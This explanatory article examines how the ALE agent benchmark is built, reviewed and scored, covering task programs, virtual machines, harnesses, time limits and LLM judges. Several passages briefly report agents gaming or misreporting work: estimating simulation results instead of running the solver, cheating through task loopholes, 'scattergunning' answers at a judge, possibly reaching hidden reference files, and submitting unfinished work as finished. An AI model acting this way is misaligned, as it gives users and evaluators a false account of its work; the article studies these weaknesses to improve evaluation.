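| Description | The job, in ordinary language | Open project 230057 in Moldex3D, apply the settings, run the filling, packing, cooling and warping analyses, and report the results |
| Input | The files the agent starts with | The project, a file of process settings and a blank template for the results |
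| Software | The programs the job needs | Moldex3D |
| Output | The files the agent must produce, with a correct version for scoring | The saved project after the simulation, and a completed results file |
| Evaluation | The rules for scoring | Compare each number with a hidden value from the simulation, allowing a difference of 1 percent |

Many specialists probably need the submission site's AI tools most for the scoring rules, since few of them ever have to write exact rules for marking someone else's work. But a language model can easily suggest a plausible rule where one is missing, and a busy specialist may approve it without much thought. A description that a model helped to write may also be clearer to other models than a real client's brief. Sun and colleagues do not report how much of the final wording came from these tools.

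### The moulding task in practice

An injection-moulding machine fills a mould with molten plastic, keeps the plastic under pressure while it shrinks (packing), and then cools it. The agent reports the injection pressure, the pressure when the machine switches from filling to packing, and the clamping force that holds the mould shut. These values, like the times, volume and weight, have to come from Moldex3D's solver, which calculates the physics.

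The scoring program first checks for a usable results file. A missing or malformed file scores zero. A file with every value blank also scores zero, so an agent can't earn credit by returning the template. The program then compares the numbers with the hidden ones. If they match poorly, the saved project files can still earn limited credit.

A screenshot from the run by Claude Code with Opus 4.7 shows the agent editing the packing-pressure curve. Sun and colleagues conclude that the agent should have waited for the solver's result files and copied the numbers from them instead of estimating some of the results.

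The score was 0.4762. The paper does not give the number of fields in the results file, but 10/21 rounds to this figure, so perhaps 10 of 21 values were within the tolerance.

Some of those values may not have needed a simulation. The volume depends mostly on the shape of the mould, and the process settings may largely fix the cooling and cycle times. An agent could get these right by arithmetic and still be guessing the pressures, which are the main reason to run the simulation. If that happened here, a score of almost half overstates the work's usefulness, because an engineer who received the file could not tell which values were guesses. The full pass rate avoids this problem because an agent must get every number right to earn full credit.

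### First review

Reviewers screen each new proposal and return one of five verdicts, modelled on those of academic conferences: major revision, minor revision, borderline accept, accept or strong accept. If the verdict is major or minor revision, the specialist edits the proposal and resubmits it. According to Sun's talk, an AI-assisted pass filters out weak submissions before human engineers, and then other experts, review the rest.

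None of the five verdicts is called a rejection. Sun said the team had renamed "reject" as "major revision" and "minor reject" as "minor revision" to avoid discouraging contributors, and that quality had stayed high. This was sensible for a project that depends on goodwill, but it makes the verdicts harder to interpret, because "major revision" can mean either that a promising task needs a lot of work or that the team does not want it.

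The team still drops a task if the only proposed way to score it is to ask a language model whether the result looks correct, unless engineers rebuild the task around something checkable.

All the submissions in the paper's chart of first-review verdicts count towards ALE's total. The paper does not give the number of proposals the team dropped or specialists abandoned, so nobody outside the project can work out an acceptance rate.

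The paper also puts the first review before engineers build the task, whereas Sun mentioned the build first in the talk. The paper's order is more plausible because it saves engineers from building tasks that reviewers would send back.

### From a written proposal to a program

Engineers turn an accepted proposal into a file called main.py, which has three functions. The first, load(), defines the agent's instructions and the kind of machine the task needs. The second, start(), copies the input files to the virtual machine and opens the software. After the agent stops, evaluate() scores its output from 0 to 1.

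A specialist's proposal contains both the job and the means of checking it, so the engineers also have to remove anything that might give away the answer while keeping what the agent needs to do the job. In one public task, the agent has to redesign a juice company's production scheduling after a supply shortage and a quality problem. For this task, the engineers removed the sections of the original prompt meant only for the evaluator.

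Some tasks can't be scored with a stored answer alone. In one cybersecurity task, the agent must work out a password that changes every half hour, so the scoring program presumably has to calculate the current one. The Tesla research workbook combines fixed figures from the company's 2023 accounts with live market data from Yahoo Finance, which will differ between runs.

After building a task, the engineers review it and do a dry run. If they find a gap in its logic or a missing file or program, the system automatically emails the specialist and sends back the task's log.

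Sun and colleagues do not explain exactly what a dry run involves. In the simplest version, an engineer could start the machine, put the specialist's correct files in the agent's output folder and confirm that they earn full marks. This would catch missing files, software that fails to open and many scoring bugs. It would not show that another professional could do the job from the instructions alone, and an engineer with no training in radiology or mould design, for example, would struggle to test that for tasks in those fields.

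AI agents also attempt the tasks before release. If a language model has to judge part of a task, the task's author writes the judge's questions with the agents' mistakes in these pilot runs in mind. Snorkel AI said in its June announcement that the strongest available agents try each task after it joins the benchmark, which helps the team set the task's difficulty. Such runs can expose a fault in a task if someone reads the record and finds, for instance, that the agent was looking for a file that did not exist. The score alone is much less useful for finding faults, because agents score zero on both impossible tasks and very hard ones.

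### Final review

An expert committee then reviews the finished task. Its members have to answer three questions:

- Is the reference output correct?
- Are the scoring limits neither too narrow nor too loose?
- Does the agent have enough information to reach the required result?

If reviewers find a problem, the task goes back for changes before it can enter the benchmark. About a fifth of the tasks in version 4 were still waiting for this review.

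The first question is fairly easy to answer for the moulding task because a reviewer can rerun the simulation. It is harder for the chest X-ray task because the scoring program accepts only one of the two readers' interpretations of each image, and another radiologist might disagree with some of those choices.

The right scoring limits also depend on the task. For the moulding task, a limit of 1 percent seems reasonable if the agent uses the version of Moldex3D that produced the reference values. A different version might calculate slightly different pressures, so a correct simulation could lose marks. When a score combines several measurements, the reviewers also check each one's weight.

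Other benchmarks have had scoring limits that were too strict or too loose. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) examined scoring programs for the data company Scale AI. One of its examples is a task from OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the computer-use test OSWorld, in which the agent schedules a meeting by email and calendar. An agent that books the meeting with a small difference in timing or format gets zero, the same as one that does nothing. The paper also describes scoring rules loose enough to give more than 80% to a blank template or an unedited original file.

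The Go task shows why the third question matters. The agent gets only a picture of the final board, the first five moves and some details about the game. Players can reach the same final position through many orders of moves, and the picture does not show captured stones. The task may still be fair if the scoring program accepts other orders, or if the details are enough to identify a published game. A reviewer who does not know Go could easily miss this ambiguity.

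It therefore matters who the reviewers are, but the paper is vague about this. If only the 15 members of the advisory committee reviewed tasks, each would have had to check about 78 of the nearly 1,170 that had passed by version 4, many of them far from their own subjects. The introduction mentions "expert committees" in the plural, so other specialists probably did much of the reviewing.

### How reliable the checks are

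These stages should catch many missing files, vague instructions and careless scoring rules, but there is no published measure of how well they work. Version 4 does not report how often reviewers agreed with each other or what share of the admitted tasks turned out to be faulty. It also describes no trial in which a second expert did the tasks using only what the agent receives.

Such a trial would be the most direct test. METR, which evaluates what AI agents can do, used to pay outside contributors for tasks, and in most cases it would pay only for a task with a documented run in which a person had attempted it with the agent's resources. *Quality Assurance*, its guide for those contributors, warns that the first version of a task often has bugs, such as missing files or a loophole that lets the agent cheat.

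When an ALE task comes from a finished project, the specialist has already shown that the job is possible. But the specialist had a full set of files and remembered what the client wanted, so they are a poor judge of whether the instructions are complete. A missing detail may seem too obvious to them to mention.

Having a second expert repeat every task would be very expensive because some take days. Repeating a random sample of 30 public tasks would cost far less, give at least a rough idea of the error rate, and show how long the tasks take.

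Checking whether scoring programs accept wrong answers would take less work. Shi and colleagues had coding models write 603 scoring programs, all of which gave full marks to the correct reference answers. The researchers then took 38 tasks and changed the most important number in each finished document, an error that would make the document useless in practice. None of the 38 programs failed the altered document. Twenty-five gave it full marks, and the other 13 detected the wrong number but lowered the total score by only 0.4% to 10.7%, because so many other items were still correct.

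These results do not give an error rate for ALE, because they come from Scale AI's own tasks and from programs written by language models. ALE's full pass rate is also stricter than an average score. Any of the 13 programs that detected the error would have denied the agent a full pass, even where the score barely changed, but the other 25 would still have passed the document.

The Berkeley team could run the same test without recruiting more experts. In the moulding task, an engineer could change the clamping force in a correct results file by 20% and check that the file no longer received full marks. Sun and colleagues do not report a systematic test of this kind.

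### Evidence of faulty tasks and repairs

There is little public evidence about how many ALE tasks are faulty. No outside group seems to have published an audit of them by early December 2026. Shi and colleagues name ALE as a benchmark that relies on scoring programs, but their examples come from OSWorld 2.0 and Scale AI's own tasks. The ALE paper describes how the team sends faulty tasks back for repair before admitting them, but it lists no faults found afterwards and no corrections.

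SourcePulse, a site that tracks open-source software, counted five issues and 20 pull requests (proposed code changes) in the project's public code over 30 days soon after the launch. These totals do not separate faulty tasks from installation problems and new features.

The team seems to have revised a few of the public tasks. A task about combining the saved pieces of an AI model has "V2" in its title, and the team labels a supply-chain task as a "recovered" version of an older one. The labels do not include a reason for the changes.

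The size of the public set has also changed. Snorkel AI has listed 147 public tasks on an archived leaderboard, three fewer than the 150 in the paper's main count. The other three may have been faulty, but tasks can also be removed because of a software licence or the planned rotation of public tasks.

Outsiders can check part of the work. The instructions and input files for the public tasks are open, but the team requires people to apply for the correct answers and wait for manual approval. Applicants must agree not to share the files, train models on them or show them to an agent during a test. These rules make cheating harder, but they also slow down anyone who wants to check the answers. The access page showed only nine downloads in the previous month. The private tasks are harder still to check, because outsiders cannot see even their instructions.

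Sun and colleagues had OpenAI's Codex summarise each failed run by Claude Code with Opus 4.7, and then had GPT-4o sort the summaries by cause. They attributed 47% of the failures to a poor approach, 31% to a lack of understanding and 22% to execution. Their list of possible causes does not include a mistake in the task, so if the reference answer was wrong or the instructions were incomplete, GPT-4o still had to assign the failure to the agent or to a technical problem such as a timeout. The 10% of failures that it attributed to the wrong output format would be a good place to look for scoring rules that are too strict.

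Some faults in the set-up also look like failures by the agent. Most of the scoring programs first check that all the reference files are present, and return zero if one is missing. This prevents a broken task from raising an agent's score, but it can lower the score of an agent that did the job correctly.

When an agent earns full credit on a task, it shows that the task can be done and that the scoring program accepts a result other than the specialist's own. The hardest tasks have the least evidence of this kind. In version 4's main results, only four combinations of harness and model fully passed any of the 38 tasks in the hardest tier, and each passed one, so at least 34 of the tasks had no full pass. Those tasks may just be very difficult, but the evidence that they can be solved comes only from the specialist's original work and the team's reviews.

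Stronger models are gradually providing this evidence for the rest of the public set. Claude Opus 5.5 later passed about 56 of the 147 tasks (38.2%) on Snorkel AI's archived leaderboard. AI companies also have a reason to report scoring errors that hurt their own models, and Sun said the team gives the companies full records of the runs.

Even a task that an agent has passed can break later if it relies on a live website. Two public tasks require the agent to download hundreds of Chinese annual reports from the financial site East Money, and the Tesla workbook depends on the layout and content of Yahoo's pages. If either site changes or blocks automated visitors, the tasks that use it can become harder or impossible even though nobody has edited them. The team would have to keep rerunning such tasks to detect the problem.

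## The computers and tools agents were given

Sun and colleagues separate each test in ALE into the task, the agent and the environment (the computer where the agent works). These three parts exchange information in a fixed way, so a researcher can test a new model without rewriting the tasks, or move a task to another kind of machine without changing its instructions.

### The task's program

Each task's program runs its three functions in a fixed order. The first, load(), describes the task and the machine it needs, without connecting to or changing any computer. Next, start() prepares the machine. If copying the input files and opening the software is not enough, start() can also press keys, click and take screenshots. The agent then receives the instructions from load(), along with settings such as file locations, and begins work. When the agent stops, evaluate() scores its files.

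Agents can also search the web, where pages may change between runs. According to SourcePulse's summary of the project's public code, the software records every run in full, so researchers can at least check afterwards what an agent found.

### The machine

Each agent works on a Linux or Windows virtual machine that already has the professional software for the task. The files are in four folders. The agent reads its starting material from "input", uses the programs in "software" and saves its finished work in "output". The fourth folder, "reference", is hidden and contains the expert's correct result.

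Keeping the reference folder off the machine until the agent has stopped is safer than relying on file permissions alone, which an agent that controls a computer can sometimes get around. In the June talk that Snorkel AI published, Sun described an isolated location that agents cannot reach, which suggests that the team does something like this.

The default machine has four virtual CPUs (each a share of a physical processor) and 16 GB of memory, which makes it roughly as powerful as an ordinary office laptop. Tasks that need a graphics card, such as 3D rendering and some simulations, run on a larger machine with an NVIDIA L4, a data-centre card. A few tasks with heavy numerical work get extra memory or processors.

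Sun and colleagues write that all the tasks ran on Google Cloud. But in a passage on tool names, they mention an "Azure desktop", their term for the hosted Windows system used for tasks with graphical software. Azure is Microsoft's cloud service, so the two statements conflict. Perhaps the team moved its Windows tasks to Google and left the old term in the paper. SourcePulse describes a Google Cloud set-up with both Windows and Linux machines, which fits that explanation. If some of the published results did come from Azure, the hardware details above would not apply to them, and a long simulation might have run faster or slower than those details suggest.

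Outsiders can run the public tasks themselves. According to SourcePulse, the one-time Google Cloud set-up takes about ten minutes, and Google's $300 free trial covers it. Agents Last Exam's *Request access to the ALE task data archive* describes another option, running the tasks on one's own computer with Docker, which keeps programs in isolated containers. These users download a single archive with the input, software and reference files. The archive includes the correct answers, so the same access rules apply.

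Commercial software is probably a bigger obstacle. A laboratory would need a Moldex3D licence to repeat the moulding task. Snorkel AI mentions an "unlicensed track" in its June announcement, presumably for tasks that need no paid software.

### The tools

Harnesses use different names for their tools, but most offer the same basic set:

- a shell, which runs typed commands and programs
- file tools, which read, write and edit files, find them by name and search their contents
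- web tools, which search the internet and fetch pages
- tools for starting and stopping sub-agents

A sub-agent is an extra agent that takes on part of the job. It works with its own record of steps and returns only a summary, so the main agent has less to keep track of. Some sub-agents can use every tool, while others can only read files and look around.

Most of these harnesses began as command-line programs and could not operate a desktop. The Berkeley team therefore built a bridge that gives every agent the same 14 desktop actions. The bridge uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools.

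| Group | Actions |
|---|---|
| Keyboard | Press keys; push keys down; release keys; hold keys for a set time; type text |
| Mouse | Move; click; drag; push a button down; release a button; scroll |
| Other | Take a screenshot; report the cursor's position; wait |

To change the packing pressure in Moldex3D, for example, an agent would take a screenshot, find the right box, click on it, type a number and take another screenshot to check the result. A person does this in a few seconds, but the agent may have to run its model at every step. Sun estimated in June that agents were about 50 times slower using a GUI than using the command line.

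Sun and colleagues call this arrangement "GUI-as-Tool" because the desktop actions are in the same list as the shell and file tools. A single model uses all of them, so it can read an error message in the shell, look at the program's window and then edit a file without having to pass this information to another model.

Some models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.1 and MiniMax M2.7, cannot process images. For these, the team added a sub-agent that uses a model that can. The main model describes in words what to do on the screen and relies on the sub-agent's reply. This lets the team test more models, but each of these models' scores also depends on the sub-agent's model. If DeepSeek fails a design task, the cause may be DeepSeek's plan, the other model's image recognition or a communication error between the two.

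### What makes an agent a generalist

Sun and colleagues define a generalist computer-use agent by five layers, which they name after parts of the body. The table compares the two older kinds of agent.

| Layer | What it covers | Command-line agents | GUI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | The model's reasoning and planning | Full | Full |
| Eyes | Seeing the screen through screenshots | None | Full |
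| Body | The control loop and the management of long jobs | Full | Limited |
| Hands | The tools the agent can use | Full | Mostly mouse and keyboard |
| Feet | The system on which its actions take effect | Full | Restricted |

A generalist has all five in full. On a long task, the Body also condenses the record of earlier steps. The harness first clears old tool results. If that does not free enough space, it uses a model to summarise the older parts of the record, and as a last resort it cuts the record off at a fixed length. An agent may lose a detail from the instructions or an early file if the summary leaves it out.

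The five layers describe only an agent's equipment. Codex and Claude Code count as generalists once the team has added the desktop actions, even if the model often clicks in the wrong place. "Generalist" in ALE's results therefore means that an agent could try both kinds of work, and only its score measures how well it did.

The Feet also fit awkwardly with the separation of agent and environment. In ALE, the agent's actions take effect on the virtual machine, which belongs to the environment and is meant to be the same for everyone. In the June talk, Sun used a simpler version with only a brain, eyes, hands and body, and counted the virtual machine as part of the body.

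### ALE-Claw, the team's own harness

Commercial harnesses have many features that a benchmark does not need. To find out whether the basic parts were enough, the team built a simplified harness called ALE-Claw from OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant.

OpenClaw can run scheduled jobs, receive messages through several channels, and load plug-ins and extra skills. Sun and colleagues removed these features, which shortened the standing instructions to the model by about 65%. They also rewrote the main loop in Python because the original TypeScript code was hard to connect to their desktop-control software. They kept OpenClaw's methods for managing a long record almost unchanged.

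The June leaderboard that Snorkel AI published has results for five harnesses with the same model, GPT-5.5.

| Harness | Full pass rate | Mean score | Total running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 25.0% | 43.0% | 80 h 37 min |
| ALE-Claw | 23.0% | 45.8% | 47 h 20 min |
| OpenClaw | 21.1% | 41.0% | 92 h 51 min |
| Cursor | 20.7% | 39.6% | 82 h 13 min |
| Droid | 19.1% | 38.6% | 88 h 10 min |

ALE-Claw had the highest mean score and took about half as long as OpenClaw, so the parts the team removed do not seem to have helped with these tasks. The comparison may favor ALE-Claw slightly, since the same team wrote the benchmark and could have noticed during development what the public tasks required.

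Sun said in the talk that a well-designed lightweight harness could cut costs by 41% with no meaningful loss of performance. The saving seems to depend on the model. In an earlier version of the paper's results, ALE-Claw with Claude Opus 4.7 cost $1,141 over the public tasks and passed 19.5% of them, while Claude Code with the same model cost $410 and passed 14.1%.

Researchers can also keep ALE-Claw fixed while they compare models, or remove one component and measure the effect on the score. This is hard to do with a commercial product whose makers keep changing it.

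### How much of the work needs a screen

Sun and colleagues write in their introduction that most ALE tasks mix graphical and command-line work, but their figures only weakly support "most". Graphical software is the main tool in 34% of the public tasks. Some of the others may need it for a smaller part of the job, but the paper gives no count of these.

Agents used the desktop even less than this figure suggests. Desktop actions were a small share of tool calls for most combinations of harness and model. Graphical work takes many calls, since every click and screenshot counts as one, while a single shell command can process a whole folder of files. If agents had done a third of their work on the desktop, desktop actions would probably have made up well over a third of the calls.

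ALE-CLI is further evidence that many tasks do not need a screen. It contains the public tasks that run on Linux and that command-line agents can attempt. Version 4 of the paper counts 105 of them, or about 70% of the public set. (An earlier version gave the number as 103 in one place and 106 in another.) This share and the 34% of tasks that mainly use graphical software add up to slightly more than 100%, which suggests that an agent can attempt a few of those graphical tasks without seeing the desktop.

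The team uses ALE-CLI to compare command-line agents with generalists, and ALE with the earlier command-line test Terminal-Bench, which is about the same size. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 82% of Terminal-Bench but only about a quarter of ALE-CLI, so ALE is much harder even without its graphical tasks. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 passed 16.5% of ALE-CLI in the earlier version's results, while four command-line agents with the same model passed between 9.0% and 13.2%. Claude Code could see the screen and the others could not, but the harnesses differ in many other ways, so its lead may have nothing to do with seeing the screen.

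Agents can work without the screen because many graphical programs also accept commands. For example, the computer-controlled cutting task uses PowerMill, which engineers normally operate through windows and menus. The team's scoring script controls PowerMill through a programming interface instead, and an agent that knows about such an interface has little reason to click through the menus.

In the June talk, Sun answered, using the 3D brain viewer as an example, that only the finished files matter. This is a reasonable rule for a test of useful work, because an employer would rarely object to an employee writing a script instead of clicking through menus. Requiring the GUI would also reward agents for imitating people when a faster method was available.

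Sun and colleagues complain that agents use the GUI less than the tasks demand, and that agents without specialist knowledge fall back on improvised scripts instead of the intended software. Such shortcuts can work in one task and fail in another. The chest X-ray task could not be answered reliably without looking at the images, but Claude Code with Opus 4.7 looked closely at only a few of the nine. It decided the rest from the coordinates of the readers' boxes and some rules of thumb, and it scored 0.333.

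Sun also expects graphical interfaces to remain important, since game companies are unlikely to open their internal systems to agents and many business programs have few or no typed commands. If that is right, employers will want to know whether an agent can operate unfamiliar software by looking at the screen. An agent's overall ALE score is weak evidence of that ability, because it may have passed most of its tasks through the command line. OSWorld, which tests the use of desktop programs directly, is narrower but more relevant.

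The team could fairly easily test how much the 14 desktop actions affect scores. They could take the tasks whose main tool is graphical software and run the same model in the same harness with and without those actions. If the scores barely changed, those tasks would not be testing skill with graphical software.

### The five-hour limit

An agent has at most five hours for each attempt. After that, the harness stops it and evaluate() scores whatever is in the output folder. In version 4 of the paper, 3.8% of runs reached the limit. The rate was 3.1% in the easiest difficulty tier, 3.2% in the middle tier and 6.4% in the hardest. The overall rate in other versions ranged from 2.9% to 4.3%.

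The rates also differ by harness, from 5.7% for OpenClaw to 0.3% for OpenHands. ALE-Claw's rate was 1.2%, but comparing it with OpenClaw's is unfair because the team ran OpenClaw with a dozen models, some of them slow. The time limit includes the time an agent spends waiting for its model to reply.

Most runs finish long before five hours. If the running times on the June leaderboard cover one attempt at each of about 150 tasks, Codex with GPT-5.5 averaged 32 minutes per task and Claude Code with Opus 4.8 averaged about three hours. On the later leaderboard that Snorkel AI archived, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged about 75 minutes over 147 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra about an hour.

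These times are much shorter than the days or weeks that specialists took on the same projects. Much of the difference is speed, since a model can read a long company report in seconds and write a program in a minute or two. A specialist's days may also include meetings, other work and waiting for a client.

But agents also stop too soon. Excluding timeouts, Sun and colleagues attribute 17% of the failures by Claude Code with Opus 4.7 to incomplete or abandoned work. In the animation task, the agent had to reproduce about 13.6 seconds of movement but submitted a video of about 4 seconds as finished work, so more time would not have helped.

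For most tasks, then, the five-hour limit probably makes little difference to the results. This is less certain for the hardest tier, because timeouts there were several times more common than full passes. Snorkel AI put the average full-pass rate in this tier below 1% in June. Runs that reached the limit in this tier had a mean score of 1.3 out of 100, compared with 7.0 for the others. The agents could have been stuck, or some could have been waiting for a long calculation, since an unfinished simulation may earn nothing. The team could distinguish these cases by repeating the same runs with a limit of, say, 24 hours.

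The limit also restricts which projects can become tasks. Some of the hardest public tasks need a lot of computation, such as training a controller for a humanoid robot or calculating how silicon absorbs light. A researcher can leave a job like this running over a weekend, but in ALE it has to finish within five hours on the machine that load() requests, and the agent needs part of that time to set up the calculation and check the results. A longer project would have to be shortened or given a faster machine. The three questions in the final review don't cover whether the work fits into the time available.

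People who work on a project for several days can return to a problem the next day, show a draft to a colleague or revise their plan when the client sends new information. An ALE agent works in a single session with no one to ask. Its score shows whether it can produce the finished files under those conditions, but is weak evidence of how it would manage a week-long project.

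## How finished work is scored

An agent in ALE may produce a spreadsheet, a 3D part or a video, which the evaluate() function scores from 0 to 1. The function compares the agent's files with a standard, usually the expert's own result, then combines the comparisons into one score. Sun and colleagues give task builders a short list of methods for each step, so two tasks in the same field may use different methods.

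### Seven kinds of comparison

| What the program compares | How it decides | Example task |
|---|---|---|
| Exact value | The answer must match a stored value | Find the hidden code in a practice program |
| Table of values | Each field has a correct value and a permitted error | Extract figures from a company's annual report to US regulators |
| Geometry | The program measures the distance between two surfaces | Write instructions for cutting a part |
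| Visual appearance | A model that can process images compares pictures | Rebuild an existing role-playing game |
| System state | The program runs the system through fixed steps and records the result | Simulate a building's energy use |
| Free text | A language model answers specific questions about a report | Summarise research on Tesla's shares |
| Executable program | The agent's program runs on test cases that the agent has not seen | Build a data pipeline |

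The practice program is the "snake_crackme" puzzle. The agent saves the code it has found to a text file. The scoring program converts the text to a hash, a fixed-length string that changes completely if one character of the input changes, and compares it with the hash of the correct code. Working backwards from a hash to a long code is practically impossible, so the team can publish the scoring program without giving away the answer.

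Few professional results are a single correct string. For the annual report, the program checks a list of fields and gives credit for each one that falls within its limit. Most tasks in finance, accounting and clinical data are scored this way, and the 1 percent limit in the moulding task is a similar tolerance. In the June talk published by Snorkel AI, Sun said the team keeps a pool of acceptable answers when a task has several distinct correct ones.

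The last row of the table covers work that has to run. A data pipeline collects records, cleans them and stores them in a new form. Reading its code is a poor way to find out whether it works, so the scoring program runs it on held-back data and counts the correct results. The building simulation is scored similarly, except that the program compares a record of the system's behaviour with the expert's record.

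Some tasks need two measures because one would be easy to exploit. In a genome task that Snorkel AI describes, the agent looks for variants, the places where a person's DNA differs from a reference sequence. Its score depends on precision (the share of reported variants that are real) and recall (the share of real variants it reported). An agent that reported far too many variants could have perfect recall but would have very low precision.

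Most tasks combine at least two kinds of comparison. In the Tesla task, for example, code checks the figures in the workbook and a language model answers questions about the written summary. A few tasks also give credit for milestones. Sun gave the example of a task that begins with downloading a particular file. The program checks for that file and gives partial credit for it even if the later steps fail.

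In 88.5% of the published workflows, the scoring code runs outside the agent's virtual machine, on files copied from it, so anyone with the saved files and the correct answers can repeat the scoring without restarting the machine. The other 11.5% need software that is hard to move, such as the program for planning cuts, so their scoring code runs on the virtual machine.

### Four ways of combining the results

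The most common method is gate-and-score. A gate is a condition that the work must meet before it can earn any points, such as that a file opens without errors. If the work fails the gate, the whole task scores 0. If it passes, the program measures its quality on a continuous scale.

A weighted rubric adds several measurements together, and the expert decides how much each one counts. An averaged checklist uses yes-or-no questions, and the score is the share answered yes, so seven out of ten gives 0.7.

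The fourth method is for folders of files. The program matches each of the agent's files with the expert's version, scores each pair and averages the scores. If an agent edited ten photographs, nine perfect pictures and one black one would average 0.9. The average is a fair measure of progress, but the photographer would still have to redo the tenth picture. The score also depends on how the program treats missing files. If it averaged only the pairs it could match, an agent could raise its score by leaving out its worst work.

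These methods can be combined, and a gate often comes before a weighted rubric or a checklist. To estimate how common gates are, Sun and colleagues searched the scoring code for places where it returns zero early. The great majority of scoring functions have at least two such places before they calculate a graded score. This count probably overstates the number of gates on quality, because a function also returns zero early when a reference file is missing or the agent has produced nothing.

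### The machining task step by step

In the machining task, called "gcode", the agent plans the path of a cutting tool that will carve a part out of a solid block. The scoring program uses the cutting software PowerMill and works in three steps:

1. It checks the path for collisions and gouges, which are cuts into material that should remain. If it finds any, the score is 0.
2. It simulates the cutting and saves the finished shape as a 3D model.
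3. It samples 10,000 surface points and measures the distances between the agent's part and the expert's.

The score for a path that passes the first step is:

score = 0.70 × (share of the surface within 0.3 mm) + 0.30 × (share of the surface within 2.0 mm)

If 60% of the surface is within 0.3 mm of the correct shape and 90% is within 2.0 mm, the score is 0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.69.

Any point within 0.3 mm is also within 2.0 mm, so it counts in both shares and earns full credit. A point between 0.3 mm and 2.0 mm earns three-tenths of the credit, and a point further away earns none. A part that was off by 1 mm everywhere would score 0.30.

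The formula could not replace the gate because it measures only the finished shape. A path might drive the tool holder through a clamp and still produce a perfect part in the simulation. Without the gate, that path would score 1, even though the tool would probably break on a real machine.

The formula is less strict about accuracy. It allows errors of up to 0.3 mm, but precision parts often have to be correct to within a few hundredths of a millimetre, so an agent could earn full credit for a part that a customer would reject. Small features also have little effect on the score. If a bolt hole accounts for 1% of the surface, leaving it out would lower the score by about 0.01 at most, even though nobody could bolt the part into place. The full pass rate is a better guide to such omissions, because a single sampled point outside this limit prevents full credit.

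The formula also ignores how long the cutting takes, which would matter a great deal to a machine shop. A path that takes ten hours to cut a part scores the same as one that takes an hour, provided the shapes match.

### Checking a role-playing game

Sun and colleagues chose a task that involves rebuilding an existing role-playing game, mota.exe, in a program called RPG Maker XP, rather than one that involves designing a new game. "Mota" is Chinese for "magic tower", and the file is probably a version of the puzzle game of that name, in which the player climbs a tower and fights monsters of fixed strength.

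The paper gives two accounts of how ALE scores the result. In the section on design, a program makes the same moves in both games and compares their maps, characters and events. Sun described much the same method in the talk, with a comparison of the game's state frame by frame. According to the appendix, the scoring program shows pictures of the two games to a vision model, which is an AI model that can process images, and asks it yes-or-no questions:

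- Did the agent make the game with RPG Maker XP? (The model should look for an orange circle like a sun in the top-left corner of the window.)
- Is the layout of the map the same as in the original?
- Is the player's status the same as in the original?

The first question is a gate, and the program averages the answers to the checklist. The team may have planned to compare game data directly and then found the pictures easier to work with. The appendix quotes the questions word for word, so it is probably the better guide to what the code does.

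The question about the player's status can help detect a monster on the chosen route that is too strong, because the player will finish the fight with less health and the number on the screen will be wrong. But the vision model has to notice the wrong number, and the pictures contain no evidence about monsters elsewhere in the tower. A program that read the game's data could check every monster.

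The gate is weaker because an orange circle in the corner of a window is only an icon, and an agent could add that icon to a game it had made with other software.

### Why code does most of the marking

Sun and colleagues give three reasons for avoiding LLM judges, which are language models that answer questions about an agent's work. First, companies keep updating their models, so a new judge might rank the same agents differently. Second, they argue that a general question, such as whether a result looks right, is too vague to separate correct work from nearly correct work. Third, code gives the same answer every time, and anyone with the files can rerun it without paying for a model. Sun added in the talk that judges agree poorly with each other on subjective questions.

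The team reduces the first problem by recording the judge model and the questions with each result. Someone can then repeat the scoring from the saved files, but only while the company still offers that model.

The team measured how often ALE relies on LLM judges by searching the published scoring code for calls to its judging functions. They found such calls in 6.8% of workflows, and the rest use code alone. The paper does not give the number of workflows behind this percentage, but ten out of 148 would fit. The search covers only the published tasks, about a tenth of the benchmark, and could miss scripts that call a model in some other way.

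Snorkel AI describes ALE's scoring as deterministic and "not LLM-as-a-judge", which is true of the great majority of tasks but not all of them. The exceptions are mostly in games, 3D modelling, animation and audio, so LLM judges must affect a much larger share of scores in those fields than in fields such as accounting.

For these tasks, the team breaks the judgement into narrow questions and leaves the arithmetic to code. In one task, the agent must simplify a detailed 3D model made of thousands of small flat faces called polygons. The judge has to decide whether the simplified model keeps the original's outline and whether the agent has reduced the detail instead of returning the original. A program could settle the second question by counting the polygons, so under the team's own rule it should be left to code.

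Other questions are less narrow. In a task about restoring the missing parts of an object, one question is whether the whole object is "coherent and complete enough to pass". That is close to asking whether the result looks right, and the model has to decide what counts as "enough".

A mistake in scoring code is repeated every time the code runs. Terminal-Bench (2026), a command-line test, had problems in 28 of its 89 tasks, which its developers announced in May that they had fixed. Most of the agents they retested then scored higher, by up to 12.1%, so some had presumably lost marks for faults in the test. Using code removes the judge's inconsistency, but someone still has to check that the code rewards the right things.

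### Human experts and model judges in other benchmarks

OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both rely on human experts to score work. GDPval's experts compare a model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the one they prefer (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, *ShellBench*, 2026).

Experts can recognise a good result that looks nothing like the reference. They can also prefer the AI's work to the professional's, but ALE's scoring rarely allows the AI's work to rank higher. Where ALE measures the distance from an expert's result, an agent gets the highest score by matching that result.

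Using experts to score the work would be difficult because there is so much to mark. The main results in version 4 of the ALE paper cover about 30 combinations of harness and model. If each combination attempted about 150 tasks once, experts would have about 4,500 pieces of work to mark. At an hour each, that would take one person more than two years of full-time work, and the team would need specialists in all 55 fields.

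APEX-Agents, a set of 480 investment banking, consulting and law tasks from the company Mercor, uses a language model for scoring instead. Experts write about four true-or-false criteria for each task, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash checks whether the agent's output meets each one. An agent passes a task only if its output meets all the criteria.

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) tested this judge on 747 decisions that experts had made independently. The judge agreed with the experts 98.5% of the time, wrongly passing seven items and wrongly failing four. This is strong evidence that a model can apply specific criteria reliably, and it weakens the general case against LLM judges. Even so, if the errors were independent, about 6% of tasks with four criteria would contain at least one wrong decision.

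Gemini 3 Flash, the judge, was also one of the models tested, and it came first with 24.0%, one point ahead of GPT-5.2. A judge may favour its own work. In the accuracy test, Gemini 3 Flash wrongly passed only one of 84 items from its own work, a rate similar to that for the other agents, but the sample is too small to rule out a slight preference, which could be enough to decide a one-point lead.

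Agents can also exploit a judge by "scattergunning" (Mercor, 2026), which presumably means giving several answers in the hope that one will match. In September, Mercor told agents not to do this and introduced a new judge that gives such answers zero.

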